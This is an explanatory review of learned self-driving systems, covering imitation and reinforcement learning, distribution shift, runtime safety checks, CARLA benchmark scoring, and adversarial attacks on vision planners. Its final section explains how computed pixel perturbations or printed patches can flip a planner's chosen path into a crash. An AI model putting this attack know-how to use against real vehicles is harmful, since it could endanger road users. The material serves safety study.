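# Learned driving systems under unfamiliar and adversarial conditions, and whether runtime checks help

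## What a learned driving system is and what a runtime check adds

A learned driving system is driving software in which at least part of the path from sensors to controls is trained on data rather than coded by hand. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this old idea from ALVINN, an early neural network that turned road images into steering commands, to PilotNet, which in 2016 steered a real car from a front camera after training on human demonstrations. The technology is now in commercial use, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the software behind the company's driverless taxis.

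Learned driving systems can drive well on familiar roads but still make mistakes when a scene differs from their training examples or when someone alters what the sensors pick up. Engineers therefore add runtime checks, which test the system's inputs, its estimate of the scene or its planned action while the car is moving.

### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead. In a modular system, perception software uses camera images, radar and lidar (range measurements made with laser light) to identify the pedestrian and estimate their position and speed. A prediction module uses this estimate to predict the pedestrian's likely paths over the next few seconds. A planning module chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of those paths, and a control module converts that choice into brake pressure.

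Engineers can inspect each hand-over between modules, which makes a bad decision fairly easy to trace. But the hand-overs also lose information. Guan and colleagues note that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with planning, while the planner works from a summary that omits much of the original sensor data. Errors also accumulate from one module to the next.

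An end-to-end model is one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor input into a planned path or controls. Given the same images of the pedestrian, it usually outputs a series of waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a controller steers and brakes to follow them. The purest version has no entry for "pedestrian", only internal numbers that training has adjusted until the final path is right.

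Few current models are purely end-to-end. TransFuser v6, a research model, also outputs a list of detected objects and a map of the scene from above. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) relies on those outputs because a rule about pedestrians needs the pedestrian's position. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models but kept readable descriptions of objects and roads. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses the sensor data, a decoder generates a path, and a separate onboard validation layer verifies the path.

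A vision-language-action model handles text as well as the images and the path. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists three things that models without language lack: a way to inspect their reasoning, a way to steer them with explicit commands, and broad knowledge of the world. Waymo uses a burning vehicle to show why broad knowledge matters. The lane beside the vehicle may be physically clear, so geometry alone gives no reason to stop, but a language model trained on far more than driving can supply the signal to turn round or take another route.

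*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes designs that do everything in a single model from dual systems, in which a slow language model guides a fast planner. Waymo uses a dual system because it finds language models too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial reasoning. A model's written reasoning may also describe one manoeuvre while its path carries out another. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor for this mismatch.

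### Imitation and reinforcement

A policy is the rule, here a trained network, that maps what the car observes to what it does next. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded demonstrations. The recordings pair each observation with the action the driver took, and training adjusts the network until its actions are close to the driver's on average across all the pairs. Nobody has to define good driving, and recordings of ordinary traffic are plentiful. However, the average covers only situations the demonstrators encountered. A small error can carry the car into a position that the recordings rarely contain, where the next error is likely to be larger. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore treat imitation as a way to begin training a policy and doubt that it can secure long-run safety by itself.

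In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward, such as points for progress and a deduction for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward over time, so the policy learns from the consequences of its own mistakes. Xu and colleagues report that a policy often needs millions of interactions, which rules out learning by trial and error on real streets. The reward also combines safety, comfort, legality and speed into a single number, and a policy can raise that number without driving more safely. For these reasons, developers mostly use reinforcement learning to refine a policy that has already learned to drive by imitation.

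### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the system encounters in use. For example, the training data might include pedestrians crossing the road but no animals. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar simulated scenes, replaces the pedestrians with animals. Two of the models examined were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose build is closer to a person's, than to compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored.

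Definitions of "distributional shift" vary. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for familiar categories in changed conditions, such as fog or pedestrians in winter clothes, and calls an object outside the model's known categories a "novelty". The wider sense of "distributional shift", which covers both, suits driving better because the car has to cope with either.

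An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to make a model err. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern that hides people from object detectors, which are programs that draw boxes around objects in an image. They overlaid the pattern on people in test images and counted the attack as successful only if it left at least one person in the image with no overlapping box at all, since a car could still brake for someone it had partly detected. The attack succeeded on up to 52% of images when tested on detectors that had not been used to compute the pattern. The study tested only detectors, without a self-driving car acting on their output.

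Testers need different measures for the pig, which turned up by chance, and the pattern, which came from a search for the input the system would handle worst. Let L(x) be the harm that follows from the model's output on input x. Under distribution shift, x comes from some new distribution Q, and the natural measure is the average of L(x) over Q. An attacker chooses a change d from the set D of changes they can make, so the measure becomes the maximum of L(x + d) over D. If one pattern in a billion fools the detector, the average hardly changes, but an attacker needs only that one. A good record in unfamiliar scenes is therefore weak evidence of how the system will handle attacks.

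### Three places for a check

A runtime check on the input compares incoming sensor data with the system's training data. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on normal driving images rebuilds foggy or unusual scenes poorly, and a large error triggers a warning before the driving model uses the image. Ferreira and colleagues caution that the familiarity of data does not always indicate whether they are safe. An input check can stop the car for an unusual but harmless scene, or pass an ordinary image that the model is about to misread.

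A runtime check can also examine the estimated scene. It can test whether a pedestrian has vanished from one frame to the next, or whether radar detects something solid where the camera's object list has nothing. Some monitors look inside the model for patterns of activity that never occurred in training.

The last place to check is the planned action. The check tests the path or command against a rule, for example that the car must be able to stop before it reaches the obstacle. Some monitors compare the path with the predicted movements of other road users. A guard is a runtime check that also replaces any action that breaks a rule. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard that checks the final command and, if it breaks a rule, substitutes the nearest throttle, brake or steering value that the rules allow.

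Although an action check directly tests what the car is about to do, it usually relies on perception to locate pedestrians. If perception has missed a pedestrian, the check treats the road as clear and approves the plan. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors often assume that perception is reliable.

When a check rejects a plan, the car needs a fallback, usually braking or stopping. Some systems hand over to a simpler controller or a human operator. The fallback also limits how cautious a check can be, because a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, an emergency braking system with a simple laser sensor cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow a little. Recovery planning, which means finding another safe way forward after a rejection,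 is much more demanding than stopping.

### How tests score a driver

In an open-loop test, the car's actions do not change what it encounters next. The tester replays a recording, the model proposes a path, and the score is usually the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next, so if it brakes late, it is closer to the obstacle in the next frame. Most closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

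Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same models very differently. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested several models both ways, using 220 short routes in CARLA for the closed-loop test. A version of UniAD had an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres and successfully completed 9.5% of the routes. A version of TCP, trained using the internal features of an expert driving program, had an error of 1.70 metres but successfully completed 26.8%. Open-loop error ranks competent models poorly, but it can still identify a very bad one. A model that received no camera images had an error of 3.64 metres and completed no routes.

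Success rate is the share of routes the car finishes in time and without an infraction. Driving score gives partial credit by multiplying the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averaging over the routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that covers 90% of a route and runs two red lights scores 90 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 44.1.

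Partial credit can favour the less safe driver. Suppose two cars each drive a 200-metre route with an obstacle at 80 metres. One stops behind the obstacle and waits until the simulator ends the run after 180 seconds without action. The other swerves past, hits another vehicle at 180 metres and gets no further. This example ignores the separate penalty for driving too slowly.

| | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score | Success |
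|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that waits | 40% | 1.00 | 40 | No |
| Car that crashes late | 90% | 0.60 | 54 | No |

The car that crashes scores 14 points more than the car that waits, and the two have the same success rate. This matters a good deal for runtime checks because they usually make a car stop.

On long routes the same formula can instead reward stopping early. CARLA found that entrants to its public competition were ending their runs early on purpose, because every further kilometre risked another infraction that would multiply their score down. Since March 2025 the competition has used a gentler formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty factor at 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction values), and hitting a vehicle adds 0.70 to that sum. The run with the late crash would still score higher, at about 53 points. Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive use the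 older multiplying rule, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from the newer competition.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), which is 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR). It is closer to the lower of the two, so a high driving score earned through partial credit cannot fully offset a poor success rate. TransFuser++, an earlier model related to TransFuser v6, had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1% in their unfamiliar scenes, for a harmonic mean of 67.5. A model with 90 on one measure and 10 on the other would have a harmonic mean of 18, compared with an ordinary average of 50.

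### Three views

One view is that these failures call for better training, using the methods that Xu and colleagues survey: more valuable data, better simulation, and reinforcement learning on top of imitation. Another is that explicit rules should limit what the learned driver can do. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue for this, as does Waymo. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky. A third view is that the checks themselves may be unreliable, since a rule that depends on the car's perception can fail when that perception is wrong. The three views differ on whether training can ever cover enough rare events, whether a check can catch what the driving model has missed, whether stopping is a good enough response, and whether any of these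 measures works against an attacker who knows the check is there.

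## Why training data do not represent the road

A learned driving system can fail on an unfamiliar road for four reasons. The training data may contain no example of the event the car meets. The policy's small errors may put the car in positions no demonstrator drove from. The policy may have learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right action in the recordings but was not the reason for it. Finally, the recordings may come from a different city, different sensors, or a demonstrator who could see more than the car can. More data of the same kind helps a good deal with some of these problems and hardly at all with others.

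### Rare events

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress on a motorway or a horse in a tunnel, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. A million miles of recordings will include any given kind with probability 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so they will contain roughly 950 of the 10,000 kinds. With so many kinds, the car will meet an unusual event every 1,000 miles on average, and about nine times out of ten it will be a kind that is missing from the recordings.

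| Miles of recordings | Kinds they contain | Miles between events of a missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 950 | about 1,100 |
| 10 million | about 6,300 | about 2,700 |
| 100 million | nearly all | about 22 million |

The last row looks reassuring only because the example makes every kind equally rare. If there were another 100,000 kinds that each occurred once in a billion miles, a hundred million miles of recordings would miss about 90,000 of them, and the car would meet one of the missing kinds about every 11,000 miles. Nobody knows the true distribution, so nobody can tell from the size of a dataset how much is still missing. Even if an event is recorded once, the policy may not learn from it, because a single odd scene among millions of frames barely changes the average error that imitation learning minimises.

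Waymo's driving logs suggest how rare hard scenes are. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of such scenes and how they were extracted. In one case study, automatic filters selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that selection, or 0.03% of the total. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each in 11 categories, including roadworks, debris and animals on the road, cyclists losing control, and vehicles cutting in.

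If a typical scene covers a sixth of a mile (20 seconds at 30 miles per hour), 0.03% of all miles is about one hard scene every 550 miles, the same order of magnitude as the invented example. But the figure depends heavily on what counts as hard, and the categories include fairly ordinary events, such as merging on a freeway or meeting a group of cyclists. The filters also relied mostly on labels Waymo's software had given the logs, so they could easily have missed scenes that the software mislabeled.

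Collecting hard scenes is a first step, but training on them improved planning only slightly in one test. Xu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a simple baseline model on the dataset's training scenes and scored its planned paths out of 10 by how well they matched paths that human raters had graded. Fine-tuning raised the score on similar held-out scenes from 7.14 to 7.22.

### Errors that compound

Human drivers seldom drift half a metre towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples from which a policy could learn to recover from its own errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can harm a policy's performance.

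Let e be the policy's average error rate per step in the situations the demonstrator encountered, and let each bad step add a penalty of at most 1. If errors had no after-effects, the policy's total penalty over T steps would exceed the demonstrator's by up to eT. Ross and Bagnell's bound, which allows for after-effects, is eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the extra penalty can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if errors had no after-effects.

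Suppose a policy's error rate averages 0.001 over 100 steps, measured in situations the demonstrator encountered. In the worst case, all of that error falls on the first step, giving the policy a 10% chance of a wrong first action. If that action takes the car somewhere the demonstrator never went, and the policy gets every later step wrong, then one run in ten has 100 errors, for an average of 10 per run. If the error is instead spread evenly over the steps, the average is about 4.9. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it.

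In most driving, mistakes are easier to correct. Ross and colleagues also show that if a single wrong action never adds more than u to the cost of what follows, the extra cost is at most ueT, where e must be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. On an empty straight road, a small drift takes a few steps to correct, so u might be 3 and the bound 0.3. Beside oncoming traffic, u is far larger. To obtain a low error rate in the situations the policy reaches, they let it drive, ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been at each point, and add the answers to the training data. This method cannot be used with a fixed archive of recordings alone, because it needs a demonstrator to label the new situations.

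Theorists have since disagreed about how bad a fixed archive is. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that accumulated error need only grow in proportion to T if training uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator actually did. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator exactly, and the result in this form applies to a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, whereas human drivers vary.

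In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reach a much more pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as steering, which vary along a scale. They construct problems in which the errors of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone grow exponentially with T, even though the underlying system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. They point out that the earlier guarantees require a kind of accuracy that no learner can achieve with continuous actions.

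Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of positions avoid this problem, and having the policy commit to several actions at a time helped in the paper's simulations. Driving models plan several seconds ahead, but a car that replans at every frame carries out only the beginning of each plan, so it may gain less. None of these theorems gives the actual rate at which errors grow for a car on a street. They establish that a low error on recordings sets no useful limit on the error in use, which is consistent with the wide gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes that kind of gap partly to the changed observations and partly to imitation itself, which gives the policy no feedback on the long-term consequences of its actions.

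### Shortcuts

Drivers usually continue what they are already doing, so a policy can score well by continuing the car's past motion while making little use of information about the road. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that about 75% of nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, is simple straight driving.

Researchers tested how far VAD, an end-to-end model, relies on its speed reading as a shortcut by falsifying that reading while leaving the camera images alone. VAD's average path error was 0.61 metres with the true speed, 3.05 metres with half the true speed and 5.54 metres with a reading of zero. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the zero reading cut its success rate from 16.9% to 3.5%. Some of this loss is reasonable because any planner needs to know its speed, but the images still showed the road and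 did little to offset the false reading. A redesigned model that keeps the speed reading out of its main scene analysis did better, though its error still rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres.

Navigation data offer another shortcut. In CARLA, a policy receives a target point, a position some way along the route. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found in *LEAD* that TransFuser++ had learned to steer for this point. The model swerved towards it when it lay in the next lane, regardless of traffic, and even when it lay inside a solid obstacle. This happened in clear weather on open roads with few other cars. The habit had also been useful, because the target point pulled the car back whenever it drifted and so kept errors from compounding. After Nguyen and colleagues weakened the model's dependence on the target point, most infractions became rarer, but the car left its route more often.

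CARLA's standard roadworks always combine traffic cones and a warning sign with an obstruction in the lane. A policy that has learned to change lane when it detects a cone therefore does as well there as one that has learned to avoid occupied space. Distinguishing the two policies requires a scene in which the cones and the obstruction do not appear together.

### Other places, sensors and demonstrators

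Even a policy that has learned no shortcuts has learned from particular roads and a particular car. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models with identical architectures but different training data, and finds differences of up to tenfold on real camera frames. It also tested five model configurations in six simulated environments. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of environments, at least two models changed places in the ranking, so testing in one environment may not show which of two models will do better in another.

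The same steering or throttle command also produces different motion in a simulator and in a real vehicle, because the wheelbase, steering ratio, tyre grip and control delay differ (*Sim2Real-AD*, 2026). A policy that has learned how far to turn the wheel on one car will be slightly wrong on another, and these small errors compound.

A less obvious mismatch is that the learner has less information than its teacher. Research models in the CARLA simulator usually learn from an expert program that reads the exact position and speed of everything in the simulation. When the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the learner, which has only its sensors, gets an example of a car braking for no visible reason. It also gets examples of the program passing other vehicles with a tiny margin, which is safe only with exact knowledge of their speeds.

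Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this mismatch between teacher and learner matters by restricting the teacher, an expert driving program. They hid from it whatever the learner's cameras could not show, slowed it down at night and in heavy rain, and made it leave more room at junctions. They then trained the learner, TransFuser++, on the same amount of data as before. Its driving score on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about two kilometres, rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the teacher drove no better than before. On Bench2Drive's much shorter routes the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9, perhaps because each infraction multiplies the score down and a short route leaves less time for infractions. Human teachers differ from the car too, since a person can hear a siren or notice that a cyclist is about to look round.

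### Matched routes with one thing changed

CARLA's usual benchmarks test models on the kinds of scene they trained on, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Fail2Drive, the benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues that was the source of the animal examples in the previous section, is designed to distinguish memory from generalisation. *Shift & Drift* (2026) is another benchmark of how well planners generalise.

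Fail2Drive consists of 100 matched pairs of routes, which average 219 metres in length. The two routes in a pair have the same road, traffic settings and destination. One is a standard CARLA drive, and the other introduces a change from one of 17 scenario classes. Some changes, such as roadworks in the opposite lane, should make no difference. Others put an unfamiliar obstacle in the way or give the car an unfamiliar reason to brake. The rest call for behaviour that is rare in the training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and one rule-based program on every route with three random seeds.

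| Model | What it drives from | Success rate, standard | Success rate, changed | Relative change | Harmonic mean, standard to changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | 30.3 to 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | 41.2 to 33.9 |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | 52.5 to 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | 72.4 to 61.5 |
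| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | 80.9 to 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | 80.8 to 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | 86.4 to 64.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | 96.3 to 94.6 |

Across the seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, and the harmonic mean of success rate and driving score fell by 16.3%. The average success rate dropped from 63% to 48%. PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative fall, even though it reads object positions directly from the simulator and so has no perception that could fail.

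Gerstenecker and colleagues measured how much the harmonic mean fell for the four strongest learned models under each type of change. It fell by 7.2% when the car had to brake for something unfamiliar, 33.6% when it had to steer round something unfamiliar, and 53.6% when it needed a new kind of behaviour. On scenes that required no reaction, the average fall was only about 4%. Slowing down for an object ahead seems to transfer fairly well from one object to another, while waiting for a road to clear does not.

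In the blocked-road scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the road for 60 seconds and the car only has to stop. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to continue at full speed.

Another set of scenes puts a large wall across the road. Four of the five walls carry a life-size picture of a road, and the fifth is plain brick. All four models fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and even identified a car in the picture. But the pictures cannot explain all the failures, because the brick wall had none, PlanT 2.0 uses no camera images, and TransFuser++ had lidar, which is unaffected by what is printed on a surface.

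The roadworks scenes separated the cones from the obstruction. When only the large warning sign remained, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. TransFuser++ depended on the sign and dropped from 33.2 to zero without it. SimLingo's drop was smaller, from 75.7 to 56.1. All four models did badly with unfamiliar objects in the lane, scoring between 11 and 23, even when the objects were large and clearly visible in both camera and lidar data. TransFuser++'s lidar points clearly outlined one such obstacle, but the model detected no object there.

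When groups of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. Its written output often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist, presumably because the training text often gave that as the reason for driving slowly.

Some of the recorded failures are less serious than they look. With snow or stickers on stop signs, SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenes, but the model still stopped. CARLA penalised it for stopping too far short of the line. The results for single classes are also based on only about six pairs each, since the 100 pairs are divided among 17 classes. UniAD's score for steering round obstacles rose by 84% on the changed routes, from about 7 to 13, which mostly reflects noise at low scores. The averages over all 100 pairs are steadier.

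PDMLite-F2D, the rule-based program in the last row of the table, lost only 1.7% of its harmonic mean, while the learned models lost between 7.7% and 25%. But it reads the simulator's true state, so it never has to work out from an image whether a wall is there. Gerstenecker and colleagues also extended its rules to handle the new scenes, because they needed it to confirm that each scene was solvable. Its result therefore shows that the routes are drivable, but not that rules generalise. A fair test of generalisation would use rules written before anyone had seen the new scenes, with the same imperfect perception that the learned models have.

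### Real images with the pedestrian removed

Fail2Drive's scenes are synthetic. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real camera images to test whether a pedestrian near the car's path affects the car's plan. They examined six released policies: LTF, DiffusionDrive, DiffusionDriveV2, and three that include language models (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5).

They edited the input and compared the resulting plans. They first took a recorded frame with a pedestrian near the car's path and obtained the policy's plan for the next 2.5 seconds. They then obtained plans for two edited copies, one with the pedestrian erased and the background filled in, and one darkened and tinted to look like night with the pedestrian left in. To check the editing, they ran a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images, 89.9% of the darkened ones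 and 8.5% of those with the pedestrian erased.

The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore. The recording car had been standing still in most of them, so Yang and colleagues also ran every scene with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. This gave 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian went. They counted a response as avoidance if including the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and increased clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 cases (1.9%) qualified. The median gain in clearance was no more than 3 centimetres for any policy.

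In a related test on nuScenes frames, darkening the image shifted each policy's plan more than twice as far as erasing the pedestrian did. DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the darkened scenes. Collisions depended mainly on how far a policy planned to travel. DiffusionDrive's plans covered about half the distance the human driver had travelled and seldom reached the pedestrian. SimLingo's covered more than twice the human distance, and at 8 metres per second its path hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 36.6% with the pedestrian erased. A policy like DiffusionDrive can look careful in a benchmark simply because its plans are short.

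Unfamiliar places do not explain all of this. Yang and colleagues class the Singapore scenes as outside the training domain for SimLingo alone, so the result suggests that the other five policies rely on shortcuts. They tested a change of place separately, by making seven predictions from 88 Boston frames and checking them on 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four of the predictions held. The order of the policies by planned distance stayed largely the same, but only 60% of the individual measurements fell within the range estimated in Boston. The policies' rankings on two common benchmarks poorly predicted how well they kept clear of pedestrians in Singapore, with rank correlations no higher than 0.43.

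The 1.9% does not estimate how often these policies would brake for a person on a street, because the test is open-loop and a policy that would have reacted half a second later had no chance to do so. The test also pairs artificial speeds with images taken from a stationary car, and that mismatch is itself an unfamiliar input. The mismatch does not seem to explain the result, since the recorded speeds alone gave one genuine avoidance in 53 cases, also 1.9%, though the sample is very small.

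### What simulation leaves out

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to driving inside the CARLA simulator, whose images are only roughly realistic. The difference between these images and real ones is large enough to stop a model from working. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026), which presents a tool for running CARLA-trained models on other inputs, reports that such models drive hesitantly and apply almost no throttle when given real camera images.

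CARLA also offers little variety. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves CARLA benchmarks out of its comparison because their few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator. A model trained on only one layout of roadworks can easily learn to rely on the cones. A company with millions of miles of real recordings has many layouts, so Fail2Drive may overstate how brittle a commercial system would be in the same situation. In other respects the benchmark is too easy, because each route is short and contains one planned difficulty. A 22.8% fall in success rate on its routes cannot be converted into crashes per mile.

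The test software can also distort scores. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes discards the model's steering and aims the car at the target point. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. This can hide the compounding errors that closed-loop tests are meant to reveal. When they disabled the feature on a ten-route subset of the benchmark, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30% to zero, while VAD's score hardly changed. A program that used no sensors and drove towards the target point at a steady 5 metres per second scored 48.6 under the default rules. Fail2Drive uses Bench2Drive's scoring protocol and its version of UniAD, so the same override may have improved some of UniAD's results there.

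The evaluation software can also make a model look worse than it is by introducing a distribution shift. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that target points in the training data lay about 5 metres ahead of the car, while the evaluation software placed them roughly ten times as far away and moved them in jumps. Matching the target points more closely raised VAD's driving score from 52.5 to 59.3.

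## Why small or staged changes to the input mislead a driving model

Random noise in a camera image rarely changes the path a driving model plans, but noise of the same strength can make the car hit the vehicle ahead if an attacker has computed it from the model's internals. A person may not be able to tell the altered image from the original. A printed pattern on a van or billboard can exploit the same sensitivity, but it has to work from a range of distances and angles.

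### Many small changes add up

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. For DiffusionDrive, one of the planners in the pedestrian test described earlier, the list has 786,432 entries (256 × 1,024 pixels with three colour values each). Let s be a score that the network computes from these numbers, and let the gradient gᵢ be the rate at which s changes with the i-th number. If an attacker adds a small change dᵢ to each number, s shifts by approximately the sum of the products gᵢdᵢ. If no change may exceed e in size, this sum is largest when every dᵢ has size e and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes all the products positive. The sum is then e × Σ|gᵢ|.

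Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, e is 8/255 (about 0.0314), and the score's gradient with respect to each value has a size of 0.0001. Changing one value by e moves the score by about 0.000003. Changing all 786,432 values by e, each in the direction that moves the score the same way, shifts it by 786,432 × 0.0001 × 0.0314, or about 2.5. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.003, nearly 900 times less. Ordinary sensor noise resembles the random case, so a model can work reliably under such noise for years and still fail on a computed pattern of the same strength.

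A printed patch changes far fewer input values but can change each one much more. In the same example, a patch that covers 2% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 could move the score by about 0.8.

These sums are exact only if the score is a linear function of the pixels. Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate gets worse as the changes grow, and it is least reliable for patches. For small changes, it is accurate enough to help an attacker. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known attack that treats the network as linear and takes a single step along the signs of the gradients.

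### Features that predict well but break easily

The arithmetic does not explain why a network responds to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this response to the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the right answer. Some of these patterns are highly predictive, but a tiny change to the image can remove or reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features.

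As evidence, they altered images until a trained network assigned each one to a wrong category, then relabelled the images with those categories. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on this set nevertheless classified unaltered images well, so the faint patterns in the altered images must have carried real information about the categories. They also built a set that kept mainly the robust features, and a network trained on it in the usual way was harder to fool.

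On this account, non-robust features are similar to shortcuts such as the traffic cone in CARLA's roadworks. On an unfamiliar road, a cone and an obstruction may happen to appear separately, whereas an attacker deliberately changes the cue without changing the object it normally indicates. Engineers can usually fix a shortcut once they notice it, for example by collecting scenes in which the cone stands beside an open lane. This may not work for non-robust features. If a faint texture accompanies pedestrians in every natural photograph, training on more photographs will only reinforce the model's reliance on it.

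*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many brittle features are small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In a street scene, the equivalent might be the dark strip under a parked car.

Other researchers doubt that brittle features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if brittle features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some attacks use brittle features but argues that others exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of trained weights.

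The distinction matters to an attacker who does not know which model a car runs. Models trained on similar data should share the brittle features of that data, so an attack that uses those features on one model should also work on the others, while an attack on a single network's blind spot should not. All of this work concerns image classification, and driving planners have an additional weakness.

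### Choosing a path from a list

A driver often has several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A planner trained to output a single path can average the two and aim for the middle. To avoid this, many recent planners keep a fixed list of candidate paths, score each one against the current camera images, and follow the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 candidates and refines them in two steps before choosing. The GTRS family of planners uses lists of 4,096 to 16,384 candidates.

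When a planner chooses from a list of candidate paths by score, a small change to the input can switch its choice to a very different path. Suppose the path that slows down behind a stopped van scores 5.2 and the path that continues at full speed scores 5.0. An altered image that lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15 reverses their order. Each score changes by no more than 3%, but the car now drives into the van instead of slowing down behind it. A planner that computed its path directly might have shifted it by only a few centimetres after an equally small disturbance.

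In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically how a driving model can switch from a safe path to a dangerous one. Let m be the gap between the two paths' scores, and suppose that neither score can change by more than L for each unit of change in the network's internal image features. The features must then change by at least m / 2L to close the gap, which is why a narrow gap gives little protection. They present a change of this size as enough to switch the path, but the inequality shows only that a smaller change cannot. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacks actually close the gap.

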